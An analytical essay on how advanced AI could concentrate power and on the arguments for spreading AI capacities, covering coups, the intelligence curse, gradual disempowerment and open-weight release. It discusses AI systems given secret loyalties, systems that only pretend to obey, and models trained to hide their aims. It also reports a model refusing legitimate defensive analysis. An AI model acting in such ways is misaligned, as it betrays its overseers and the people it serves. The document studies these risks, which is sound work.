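# Distributing future technological capacities to prevent concentrated power: arguments and mechanisms

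## What it means to distribute a technological capacity

A technological capacity is what an actor can do with a technology, given its tools, machines, money and permissions. Someone with a data centre, a budget and a licence to operate can do far more with the same software than someone with only a laptop. Distributing a capacity means changing who has it and how many have it. Societies have faced the question of who should have printing presses, rifles and nuclear weapons. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the question because it could let a small group do work that now takes the cooperation of millions, such as writing software, staffing a government, watching a population and perhaps fighting a war.

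People who share this worry disagree about the remedy, partly because they mean different things by distribution. It can mean giving everyone a chatbot or giving everyone a vote on what the chatbot's owner may do, and either could happen without the other.

### Power and its extreme concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They borrow from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship could carry out his own will despite resistance. Neither definition requires force. A software company has power over a hospital that depends on it if the company can dictate the price and terms, even if the two never have a dispute.

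They define extreme power concentration as a small group gaining enough power to disempower most people in a way that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

The group must first acquire the power. It might do so through a lead in AI models, through control of the chips and data centres, or by combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. Stead and Hobbs include the case of a developer that makes its AI widely available and still captures almost all of the economic gain, so wide access alone does not rule out concentration.

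The group must then use its power to disempower the majority. It could do this through political, economic or military means, such as an AI-enabled coup, or by controlling what people know and believe.

Finally, entrenchment is the process by which a holder of power makes its position hard or impossible to undo. Rulers have always depended on workers, soldiers and officials, who can strike or refuse orders. If machines do the work and the fighting, such refusals do little to weaken a ruler.

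The definition is demanding because all three parts must hold. A company that monopolises one market has acquired power without disempowering most people, and a dictatorship that collapses when the dictator dies never became entrenched. Stead and Hobbs still consider such cases harmful, and they point out that repressive regimes and severe inequality already kill people. Their definition leaves borderline cases open to dispute because it relies heavily on the words "severely" and "meaningfully", and they offer no measure for either.

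### How an AI model is made and reached

The technology at issue is mostly the general-purpose AI model, the kind of program behind a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as a network of simple processing units in which the strength of each connection is a number, called a weight. During training, the network is fed enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little when the network makes a mistake. By the end, the weights capture what the model has learned (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026), so anyone with a copy of the weights has, for most purposes, a copy of the model.

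The first and largest stage of training an AI model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A second stage refines the model using narrower data and feedback on its answers, which takes less computing but a great deal of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Using a trained model to answer questions, which engineers call inference, also takes compute, meaning chips and time on them. Recent models use more of it because they work through a problem in steps before answering. For any fixed level of ability, though, the price drops fast. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports, citing Stanford's AI Index, that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

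A developer can give outsiders access to a model in two main ways. Under managed access, the developer keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) on machines it controls, and people use the model through a website or programming interface. The developer can set conditions, monitor use and withdraw the service. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall it afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily.

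Managed access lets a little capability spread even without theft. Engineers can train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, and the smaller model gains some of the stronger one's ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies distillation as one way advanced capabilities spread from closed models.

### Five things that can change hands

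Distributing a technological capacity can mean spreading any of five things: use of the tool; the tool itself (the weights for AI, the designs for other technologies); the means to build and run it, which for AI is mainly compute; the income it earns; and the right to make decisions about it. GPT-6.2, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2026, shows how differently these five can be distributed.

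Use is the most widely distributed part of AI capacity. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known service. But OpenAI has not distributed the weights of GPT-6.2, so subscribers can query the model but cannot copy it or keep it running if OpenAI switches it off.

The weights alone would not be enough either. Anyone who obtained them would still need machines to run them, and serving millions of people would take data centres, most of which a handful of companies own. Infobae's *OpenAI esperaba llegar a 70.000 millones de dólares* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments for computing capacity at about $750 billion up to the end of the decade, some fifteen times the company's current yearly revenue. The barrier is lower for smaller models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how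 organisations without advanced chips can partly work around the shortage by downloading smaller open models, running them on conventional servers and adapting them to local needs.

The income goes to a different set of people again. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Infobae, though the company was still losing money. Shareholders have a claim on any future profit. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Before then, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains, returns above a cap of 100 times an investor's original holding would have gone to the nonprofit. The reorganisation abolished the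 cap. The Foundation's shares and share rights were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Shares are not cash, but the gap suggests that income held for the public's benefit may take a long time to reach the public.

Ownership of the company does not determine who makes its decisions. The Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time, although Microsoft's stake was slightly larger at the reorganisation. Microsoft had been in a similar position for years. By 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI in return for a share of profits, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board, as Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* recounts.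 The company must now legally consider society's interests as well as shareholders', but its board decides how to weigh them.

That authority has practical effects. OpenAI withdrew the planned launch of an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after concluding that it did not meet safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The decision may well have been right, but ChatGPT's users had no part in it. The board faces some outside checks, since OpenAI needed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could reorganise. Still, the Foundation's board, which had eight directors at the time of the reorganisation, chooses the people who control a technology that a very large number of people use.

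### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies have described nearly all of these arrangements as democratising AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) identifies four different goals behind the phrase.

| What people want to democratise | What spreads | Typical means | Why people might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Access to AI tools and their benefits | Lower prices, simpler interfaces, better internet access | A tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins |
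| Development | The chance to build, adapt and examine models | Shared models, grants of compute, education | Malicious users can modify a shared model too |
| Profits | The money that AI companies earn | Taxes, philanthropy, pledges to donate windfall profits | Badly managed schemes can worsen inequality |
| Governance | Influence over how people use, build and share AI | Legislation, public hearings, citizens' assemblies chosen by lot | Volunteers may represent nobody but themselves, and national laws stop at the border |

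These goals can conflict. If the public wants to restrict a dangerous system, democratic governance means blocking some use and development. People can also benefit from a technology without having access to it. In the drug-discovery case, a few licensed researchers could run the system under controls while the medicines went to everyone who needed them.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over wider use, development and profit-sharing. They argue that these three are forms of access, which can do good or harm, and that whether access is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it affects. Those people sometimes prefer limits, as they do for certain medicines and for nuclear weapons. Whether a decision about access is democratic therefore depends on how it is made, and a decision to restrict access can be as democratic as a decision to open it.

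This is a persuasive account of the word, but it is an incomplete guide to preventing concentrated power, because a fair procedure binds a company or a state only if somebody can enforce the result. By the definition above, an assembly has little power if a company may ignore its recommendations. The four meanings also group weights and compute under "development", but it is more useful to separate them because a person can have one without the other.

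Owners do not always control how far a tool spreads. Seger and colleagues describe a range of options from full secrecy to full release, but give reasons to doubt the intermediate ones. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to academics and other approved applicants, and a week later the weights had leaked onto a public file-sharing network.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, argues that "democratization" in practice means broad access for businesses, with the owner leasing out use and keeping control. He thinks large models can hardly be offered any other way because they take so much effort to produce. That may be too strong, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation and training spread across many sites have let less wealthy developers build capable systems. But his distinction between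 leasing a technology and controlling it still holds. *The Right to AI* (2025) draws a similar distinction in legal terms, between a privilege to use a technology and a power to reshape it. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) observes that even where access is equal, people and regions differ in whether they have the knowledge and staff to use the technology.

### Orwell and Mumford

The idea that a technology's cost shapes politics is much older than AI. In October 1945, George Orwell complained in *You and the Atom Bomb* that hardly anyone was asking how difficult atomic bombs were to make. He proposed a general rule that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend towards despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon gives ordinary people a chance. Craftsmen almost anywhere could make muskets, so a population could arm itself, and popular revolt was a serious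 threat. Tanks and bombing planes favour the state because they need heavy industry.

Only three or four countries seemed able to build the atomic bomb, so Orwell expected that two or three "super-states" that could not conquer one another would rule the world between them.

He granted that the rule had exceptions, and he thought a simple weapon helps the weak only while nothing can counter it. He also saw that wide distribution could do harm as well as good. If the bomb had been as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle, he wrote, it "might well have plunged us back into barbarism", but it might also have ended the centralised police state.

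For AI, Orwell's question has different answers for building a model and using one. A frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at a given time, is very expensive to build, like his battleship. Using one is cheap, and a given level of ability gets cheaper every year.

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, the American historian and critic Lewis Mumford (1964) claimed that two kinds of technology had existed side by side since late Neolithic times. Democratic technics worked on a small scale under the direction of the craftsman or farmer, and were weak but durable. Authoritarian technics began with the first kings, who organised thousands of people into labour gangs and armies. These systems were immensely powerful but unstable, because the people in them had their own purposes and sometimes disobeyed. Mumford thought automation had removed that weakness.

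Modern authoritarian technics also differed from the pharaohs' by sharing out its products. Mumford called this a "magnificent bribe". Everyone may have abundant food, housing, transport and entertainment if they ask for nothing the system does not provide and give up any say in how it runs. In the terms used above, Mumford was describing a society that distributes use and goods widely but barely distributes the right to decide.

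So Mumford would not have accepted that making technology cheap solves the problem. He denied that the danger came from any particular invention, and he wanted to cut back the whole system until people could intervene in it again. Both essays argue from broad accounts of history, and Mumford admitted that his thesis drew on interpretations that nobody had yet rigorously criticised. The essays are therefore more useful for raising questions about AI than as evidence about it.

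### Five positions

Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, identifies three ways societies have rebalanced power after a technological breakthrough. The technology may become cheap and spread, as personal computers did. The state may restrain its owners, as eighteenth-century law restrained the owners of printing presses. Other groups may organise and bargain, as trade unions did. He doubts that any of these alone would be enough to counter extreme concentration of power.

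Proposals for AI and other powerful technologies fall into five positions, which their supporters often combine. Advocates of open release would give the technology to everyone, so that nobody holds a capacity that others lack. Supporters of differential access would equip defenders first, so that protection is in place before attackers get the same tools. Supporters of nonproliferation would keep the most dangerous capabilities in few hands, because a single malicious or careless holder could do enormous harm. Institutional pluralists accept that only a few organisations may be able to run the most powerful systems, and would divide control over them so that no one can use them alone. Economic distributors would spread computing power, ownership and income, arguing that people without their own resources cannot make much use of access or defend their rights.

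## Why concentrated capacity could be dangerous

All five positions respond to the worry that a few people with very capable machines could stop needing everyone else. People can ask a ruler for something in return when the ruler needs them, so they would have much less to bargain with if that need disappeared.

### The leverage argument

The argument starts from the premise that large projects need many people, and that their leaders have to convince those people that the work is good, or at least tolerable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours.

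Rulers' dependence on other people's labour gives those people leverage. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall or leak, and workers can strike. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, said in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that labour is a valuable good nobody can seize, even from a prisoner. Slavery and forced labour are exceptions, but rulers have needed other people to enforce them.

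Leverage also gives rulers a selfish reason to govern decently. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state that lives on income tax has a motive to build schools, roads and reliable courts because these make its citizens more productive.

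Automation could remove both reasons. AI workers would pay no income tax and, if their makers built them to obey, would never strike. Hadshar expects that automation would also make it easier to turn money into labour. A billionaire who wants more done today must find willing people with the right skills, and organisations become hard to manage beyond a certain size. The owner of an AI system could instead buy more computing time and run more copies.

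Automation can concentrate power by replacing only the people whose refusal would stop a project. But partial automation can also have the opposite effect. If machines do most of a job, the tasks that only humans can do may become the bottleneck, and the people who do them may earn more, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Hadshar said she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond the systems of late 2025.

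The timing is very uncertain. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. They gave the same odds that every occupation would be automated by 2116, almost seventy years later. Slow adoption might explain some of that gap but is unlikely to explain all of it, so neither date is very reliable.

### What mass armies suggest

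If being needed gives people leverage, they should have won more when states needed them for mass armies. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. It found that railways made it possible to field and supply huge armies in the nineteenth century, and that precision weapons made such armies less attractive in the late twentieth.

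Scheve and Stasavage's *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012) examines what ordinary people got in exchange by comparing inheritance taxes across countries from 1816 to 2000. Countries that mobilised for mass war went on to tax large inheritances much more heavily, but extending the vote had little detectable effect. This supports the leverage argument fairly well, since the state's need for soldiers seems to have done more for the poor than a formal right did.

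Their explanation, however, is more about fairness than bargaining. When governments conscripted young men and left the rich at home, it became easier to argue that the rich should pay. If machines did the fighting, this appeal to shared sacrifice would weaken, as would a threat to withhold service.

The link between armies and the vote is looser. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, while its conscript army was still fighting, and the United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam draft. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without any mass mobilisation, while Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union raised enormous armies and gave their soldiers no say in government. Leverage appears to help people who can already organise, but where people cannot, a ruler can use fear to make them cooperate.

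### Seizing a state without supporters

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI systems replace the human supporters a coup once needed. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) identifies three risk factors, all of which depend on AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers.

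One risk is an automated workforce that is openly loyal to a leader. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and a government under threat of war might deploy them without deciding how they should respond to illegal orders. Human soldiers and officials sometimes refuse such orders, but a system that puts the leader's instructions first would carry them out.

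Another danger is a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition built into an AI system to serve someone other than those it appears to serve. Forethought considers executives of AI companies the most likely culprits. If AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, few humans would be able to notice tampering, and one compromised generation could pass its loyalty on to the next. The systems might behave well in every test and eventually be deployed in the armed forces.

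The remaining risk is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Rising costs may reduce the number of leading developers, and governments may merge them for security reasons. Inside a developer, managers may have good reasons to restrict dangerous capabilities to a few people, who could then use them without much oversight. The most direct argument in Forethought's paper for distributing a capacity is that if everyone had such capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

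These risks reinforce one another. An openly loyal AI workforce could insert secret loyalties into later systems, and a leader with the best AI adviser would get better advice on how to acquire both the workforce and the secretly loyal systems. To reduce these risks, the paper proposes rules for AI behaviour, audits and shared access.

Of these scenarios, the openly loyal workforce seems the most credible, because it requires only a decision about whose orders the workforce follows. Secret loyalties are more speculative. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but in 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover, and detection may improve as concealment does.

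Small forces have taken over states before. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, according to 80,000 Hours. They succeeded because other soldiers stood aside. Mature democracies rarely have coups, since soldiers there stay loyal to the institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. A small automated force would still face the rest of the army, unless it could disable those troops or persuade them that resistance was hopeless.

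A leader may be able to concentrate power without a coup. Governments often have legal powers they barely use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use those powers to watch more people and enforce the law selectively against opponents.

### When revenue stops coming from people

Citizens could lose leverage over their government without anyone seizing power, if the government no longer relied on their taxes. Drago and Laine compare advanced AI with oil. Both take a great deal of capital to exploit, a few organisations control them, and a state that lives on the proceeds has less reason to invest in its people. They call the AI version the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, political scientists' name for the poor record of many oil and mineral states.

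A government that expects no future tax from pupils has little financial reason to pay teachers, even though parents may always want human ones. Drago and Laine suggest tracking where government revenue comes from. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies as much as those two countries depend on oil, the intelligence curse would be taking effect.

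The evidence from oil is mixed. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found a strong association between oil exports and authoritarian rule, both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He found at least some support for three explanations: that oil money let governments keep taxes low and hand out favours, that it paid for stronger security forces, and that it brought growth without the social changes that tend to produce democracy.

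Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that comparisons between countries cannot show whether oil makes them authoritarian, because countries that depend on oil may have had weak institutions all along. Haber and Menaldo instead followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on natural resources did not make them more authoritarian. Some results even suggested that it made them less so.

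Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after the upheavals of the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry from foreign companies. If they are right, averaging over two centuries hides the effect, and the danger may depend on who receives the income, which is still undecided for AI.

Institutions also matter. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund is now worth over $300,000 per citizen. Outcomes differ among autocracies too. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per head. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when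 they face a credible threat of revolt, so citizens have had some leverage even over oil-rich autocrats.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse than the oil curse, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, while AI could keep improving and replace those people too. These differences are a reason to take the analogy seriously, but the oil studies can't test their effects. The studies are better evidence that a state's revenue can shape its politics than that it necessarily does.

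### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could also lose power without any person or machine plotting to take it. The paper claims that economies, states and cultures broadly serve human interests at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to break down if they stop meeting basic human needs.

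One argument is based on the American economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70% of output and workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. People mostly produce things for other people. If AI took over production, wages would shrink, and so would the consumer spending that companies rely on to decide what to make.

Competition would push firms to hand decisions to AI, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. People may also stop training for work they expect machines to take, which makes the machines more necessary. Companies would have an interest in changing any policy that protects human influence, and growing wealth with which to do it.

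Kulveit and colleagues describe two forms of disempowerment. In the milder form, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Spreading the technology might not prevent concentration by this route. If every firm had an equally good AI system, each would still have reason to replace its staff. Equal access might stop one company from dominating the others but leave most people with no more leverage than before.

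Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but he reads them as allowing no counter-reaction that slows the process. He finds it implausible that societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology* (2016), in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

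Jedlička is right that people would fight back and that fear of the technology could change politics before the technology arrives. But resistance works through strikes, votes and spending, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to become less effective. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People have a much better chance of succeeding if they object early, while employers and governments still depend on them, than if they wait until the effects are obvious.

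### Control over what people know

People can object to a concentration of power early only if they notice it. Hadshar described to Qureshi a future America in which elections continue but hardly matter. Parties choose their candidates using AI systems run by large technology companies. Most people have no job, so candidates compete over handouts, and voters are content because they are getting richer. A small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment.

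AI could erode public understanding. Companies and governments might keep their most capable systems secret, and events might move too fast for anyone without good AI to follow. An AI adviser might favour the company that built it, either by design or because nobody checked its training for bias. Lobbyists could use AI to tailor their persuasion to each legislator.

Qureshi asked why people would trust an AI system for information about its owners. Hadshar agreed that if the systems became blatantly unreliable, people might stop using them, which would limit the harm. She worries more about moderate bias in tools that people cannot do without. She also thinks the effect on the public matters less than the effect on journalists and judges, who may need AI to sift the material they work from.

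The evidence for this route is thin. 80,000 Hours calls it the least studied of the paths to concentrated power and doubts that it would be enough by itself. It matters mainly as an aid to the others, since people who misunderstand what is happening cannot organise against a coup or a monopoly.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A company might also become so rich that existing institutions no longer constrain it. Suppose a firm produces 1% of world output and doubles its output every year, while everyone else grows by 3%. If *s* is the firm's starting share, *g* its growth rate and *h* the growth rate of everyone else, its share after *t* years is

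*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* ÷ [*s*(1 + *g*)^*t* + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)^*t*].

The firm reaches half of world output in about seven years and 99% in about fourteen. The two stages take equally long because in each, the ratio of the firm's output to everyone else's has to grow 99-fold. Small changes to the growth rates greatly change the result.

| Firm's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Years to 50% of world output | Years to 99% |
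|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 50% | 16.0 | 31.9 |
| 30% | 3% | 19.7 | 39.5 |
| 100% | 100% | never | never |

This result depends on a lasting gap between the growth rates. If a firm doubled every year for only five years and then slowed to 3%, its share of world output would level off at about 22%. By year fourteen, the firm in the first row would have grown more than 16,000-fold and the world economy about 165-fold. The firm would need land, energy, factories and raw materials on that scale, presumably bought from people whose incomes would then rise. It would also need to keep its technology from rivals and stop governments from taxing it, regulating it or breaking it up.

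Even the starting point of 1% of world output is high, since no company today earns that much. OpenAI's annualised revenue is less than a twentieth of that amount, and revenue overstates a firm's contribution to output because it includes the value of what the firm bought from others.

Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers economies whose growth speeds up as they get bigger, because AI lets them turn output directly into more labour. Under those conditions, the largest economy pulls ahead even if every country follows the same growth law. But the other countries could trade among themselves and grow faster as a bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output could not leave them behind. It would need to start with more than half.

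Davidson thinks the spread of technology is the strongest objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Lagging countries can copy what leaders had to invent, and the leader's own companies would want to sell abroad. He concludes that a leading country could probably still outgrow the rest, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

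Davidson considers the same outcome plausible but unlikely for a single company. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to acquire more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, before rivals caught up. A firm that began with $1 trillion and had nine months would have to double its capital every month, whereas Davidson estimated a doubling time of about a year after the arrival of human-level AI. He later judged faster doubling more plausible if AI had first gone through a burst of self-improvement. This scenario depends heavily on whether a lead in AI compounds like that, which is a separate question.

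### Why concentrated power might last

Past rulers have depended on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Stead and Hobbs argue that a ruler with loyal AI systems could do without such a coalition. They add that a society may come to depend on the ruler's AI to function, so overthrowing the ruler would also mean losing the technology.

Death also limits a dictator's influence, because successors have usually changed course, sometimes dramatically. That limit might disappear, since AI systems trained to preserve the dictator's values could keep applying them indefinitely.

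Rival states have also checked concentrated power. Hadshar pointed out to Qureshi that other powers conquered Nazi Germany and that the Soviet Union lost a visible competition with countries run differently. A single world power would have no such rival. If several powers survived, they might still use AI to enforce a permanent division of the world among themselves, though she stressed that nobody knows whether such binding agreements are technically possible.

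A regime that relied on machines to enforce its will for centuries could lose control of them. It would need them to keep interpreting its will correctly, with nobody independent enough to correct them. Forethought notes that a coup leader could lose power to AI systems that had only pretended to obey. The leader's subjects would have little reason to welcome that outcome, but the risk makes it less likely that one person's values would prevail for a thousand years than a simple extrapolation suggests.

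### Might power stay distributed anyway?

80,000 Hours worries about concentrated power but takes the counterarguments seriously. Power today is far from fully concentrated. More than two billion people live in electoral democracies, global income inequality is falling, and no country earns more than about a quarter of world output. AI may turn out less capable than its developers hope. Competition may keep good models cheap and widely available. Leaders who doubt that their AI is reliable may be reluctant to depend on it for a coup.

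Almost everyone would lose from extreme concentration, including most people who are powerful now. So legislators, judges, rival companies and voters all have reason to resist it, and existing law gives them some ways to do so.

A shared interest in resisting concentrated power does not guarantee coordination. AI may change things faster than institutions can respond, and those who are gaining power have reason to hide it. Hadshar also observed that existing checks evolved over centuries to work at human speed. These concerns are reasonable, but they show how resistance could fail, not that it would. On present evidence, there is a serious possibility that power will remain distributed, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

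A world with concentrated power might be comfortable. AI could make most people richer than today's wealthiest, if whoever held power allowed it. A ruler with nothing to fear would have less reason to censor or torture. The ruler might even be decent and have taken power reluctantly to stop something worse.

80,000 Hours is not convinced that people could rely on a benevolent ruler to share prosperity, for good reasons. People willing to seize power are unlikely to be a random sample of humanity, and a benevolent ruler may change or have a cruel successor. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, when nobody in the country could restrain them. Prosperity would depend on a favour that the ruler could withdraw, and the subjects would have nothing to offer or threaten. Mumford's "magnificent bribe", in which people accept a system in exchange for its material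 benefits, assumed that the system still needed their acceptance.

People would still lose something under concentrated power even if the ruler kept every promise. Many people value having a say in how they live for its own sake. A small group would also carry its own moral mistakes into the future, with fewer people in a position to point them out. Someone who cares only about welfare and trusts the ruler completely can reject the first point, but complete trust is a lot to ask.

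### How experts rate the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The survey covered 24 risks, and each expert rated the severity of only those they knew about.

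Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for expected severity, just below the three risks tied for highest at 3.49. The experts put the average chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18.0% (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) if organisations added no further safeguards, and at 11% if they adopted pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Of all participants, 23.5% named power centralisation among their three greatest concerns, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

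The 18% is the probability of a broader set of outcomes than extreme power concentration as defined here. The category also covers unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality, and "catastrophic" includes financial losses of more than $100 billion, about a thousandth of yearly world output. A rater could expect that much damage without expecting anyone to disempower the majority.

The participants were also not chosen for their skill at forecasting. Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts disagreed most about risks that have no historical record to calibrate against, including power centralisation. The survey is good evidence that many specialists take the danger seriously, but it gives little support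 for any particular estimate.

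## The case for releasing the technology to everyone

If the danger is that a small group could hold a capacity everyone else lacks, the most direct remedy is to let everyone have it. Supporters of open release argue that restricting AI for safety creates the concentration of power that people should fear. Three of them argued this at length in 2026, though they wanted to spread different things.

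### Three versions of the argument

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg (2026) rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. He wrote that this view itself "seems dangerous", according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is ‘Dangerous’*. He also predicted that widely available AI would create jobs, because people could start businesses without raising much capital. In a longer essay that August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he called a balance of power the foundation of safety.

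Zuckerberg wants to deliver "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, to everyone. If people used it through Meta's apps, Meta would keep the weights, the data centres and decision-making power. His principle supports releasing model weights, but a company could also claim to follow it without releasing any.

In *Plural AI* (2026), Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science-fiction author, argues for a world of many competing models. He says that several rival companies with closed models would be much safer than a single laboratory, and that open weights would further reduce the danger of monopoly. He compares AI to the printing press and the internet rather than to nuclear weapons. He would reconsider if he came to believe that an AI model could by itself pose a material risk of human extinction.

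In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski worries more about who can do research. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, and he does not want unconditional openness. He proposes a research commons, an institution that would pool public money, philanthropy and company contributions so that scientists could work on leading models without joining a private laboratory.

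### Nobody is fit to be the gatekeeper

All three distrust the people who would decide who gets access. Konwinski grants that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful, but argues that "good intentions are not a governance system". He cites a policy at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. The policy could silently worsen some of a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make.

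Naam's example comes from 1501, when Pope Alexander VI warned that printing could spread serious evils as well as useful books, and concluded that the Church had to control the presses. Naam thinks the pope was right to fear for the Church, but not for the world. Martin Luther later used the press to spread his attack on the Church across Germany. The example shows how easily a ruler can confuse a threat to himself with a threat to everybody. But Europe went on to fight more than a century of religious wars, so the example doesn't establish that spreading a technology is safe.

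Even an honest gatekeeper can misjudge a request. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Fable 5, but the model's safeguards could not identify this work as defensive, according to Hugging Face's head of machine learning in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. The company switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and soon contained the attack.

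These cases are good evidence that gatekeepers make mistakes and favour themselves, but weaker evidence that the world would be better off without any gatekeeper. Anthropic could have verified Hugging Face in advance, and a legislature could take decisions about access away from the companies. As Seger and colleagues point out, a public can democratically choose to restrict a technology, so someone who accepts the complaint about private gatekeepers might want a public one.

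### What an owner can no longer take back

Someone who downloads a model's weights can keep using it even if the developer raises its prices, goes bankrupt or cuts off the user's access. They can also modify it. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on top of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Airbnb told congressional investigators that closed models offered it "limited flexibility" compared with open-weight ones.

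A government can order a company to shut down a service, but, like the developer, it cannot find and erase every copy of a model's weights once they are released. It can still punish people who use them, and large businesses would probably obey a ban. Open weights therefore protect a dissident or a foreign user more than they protect a bank.

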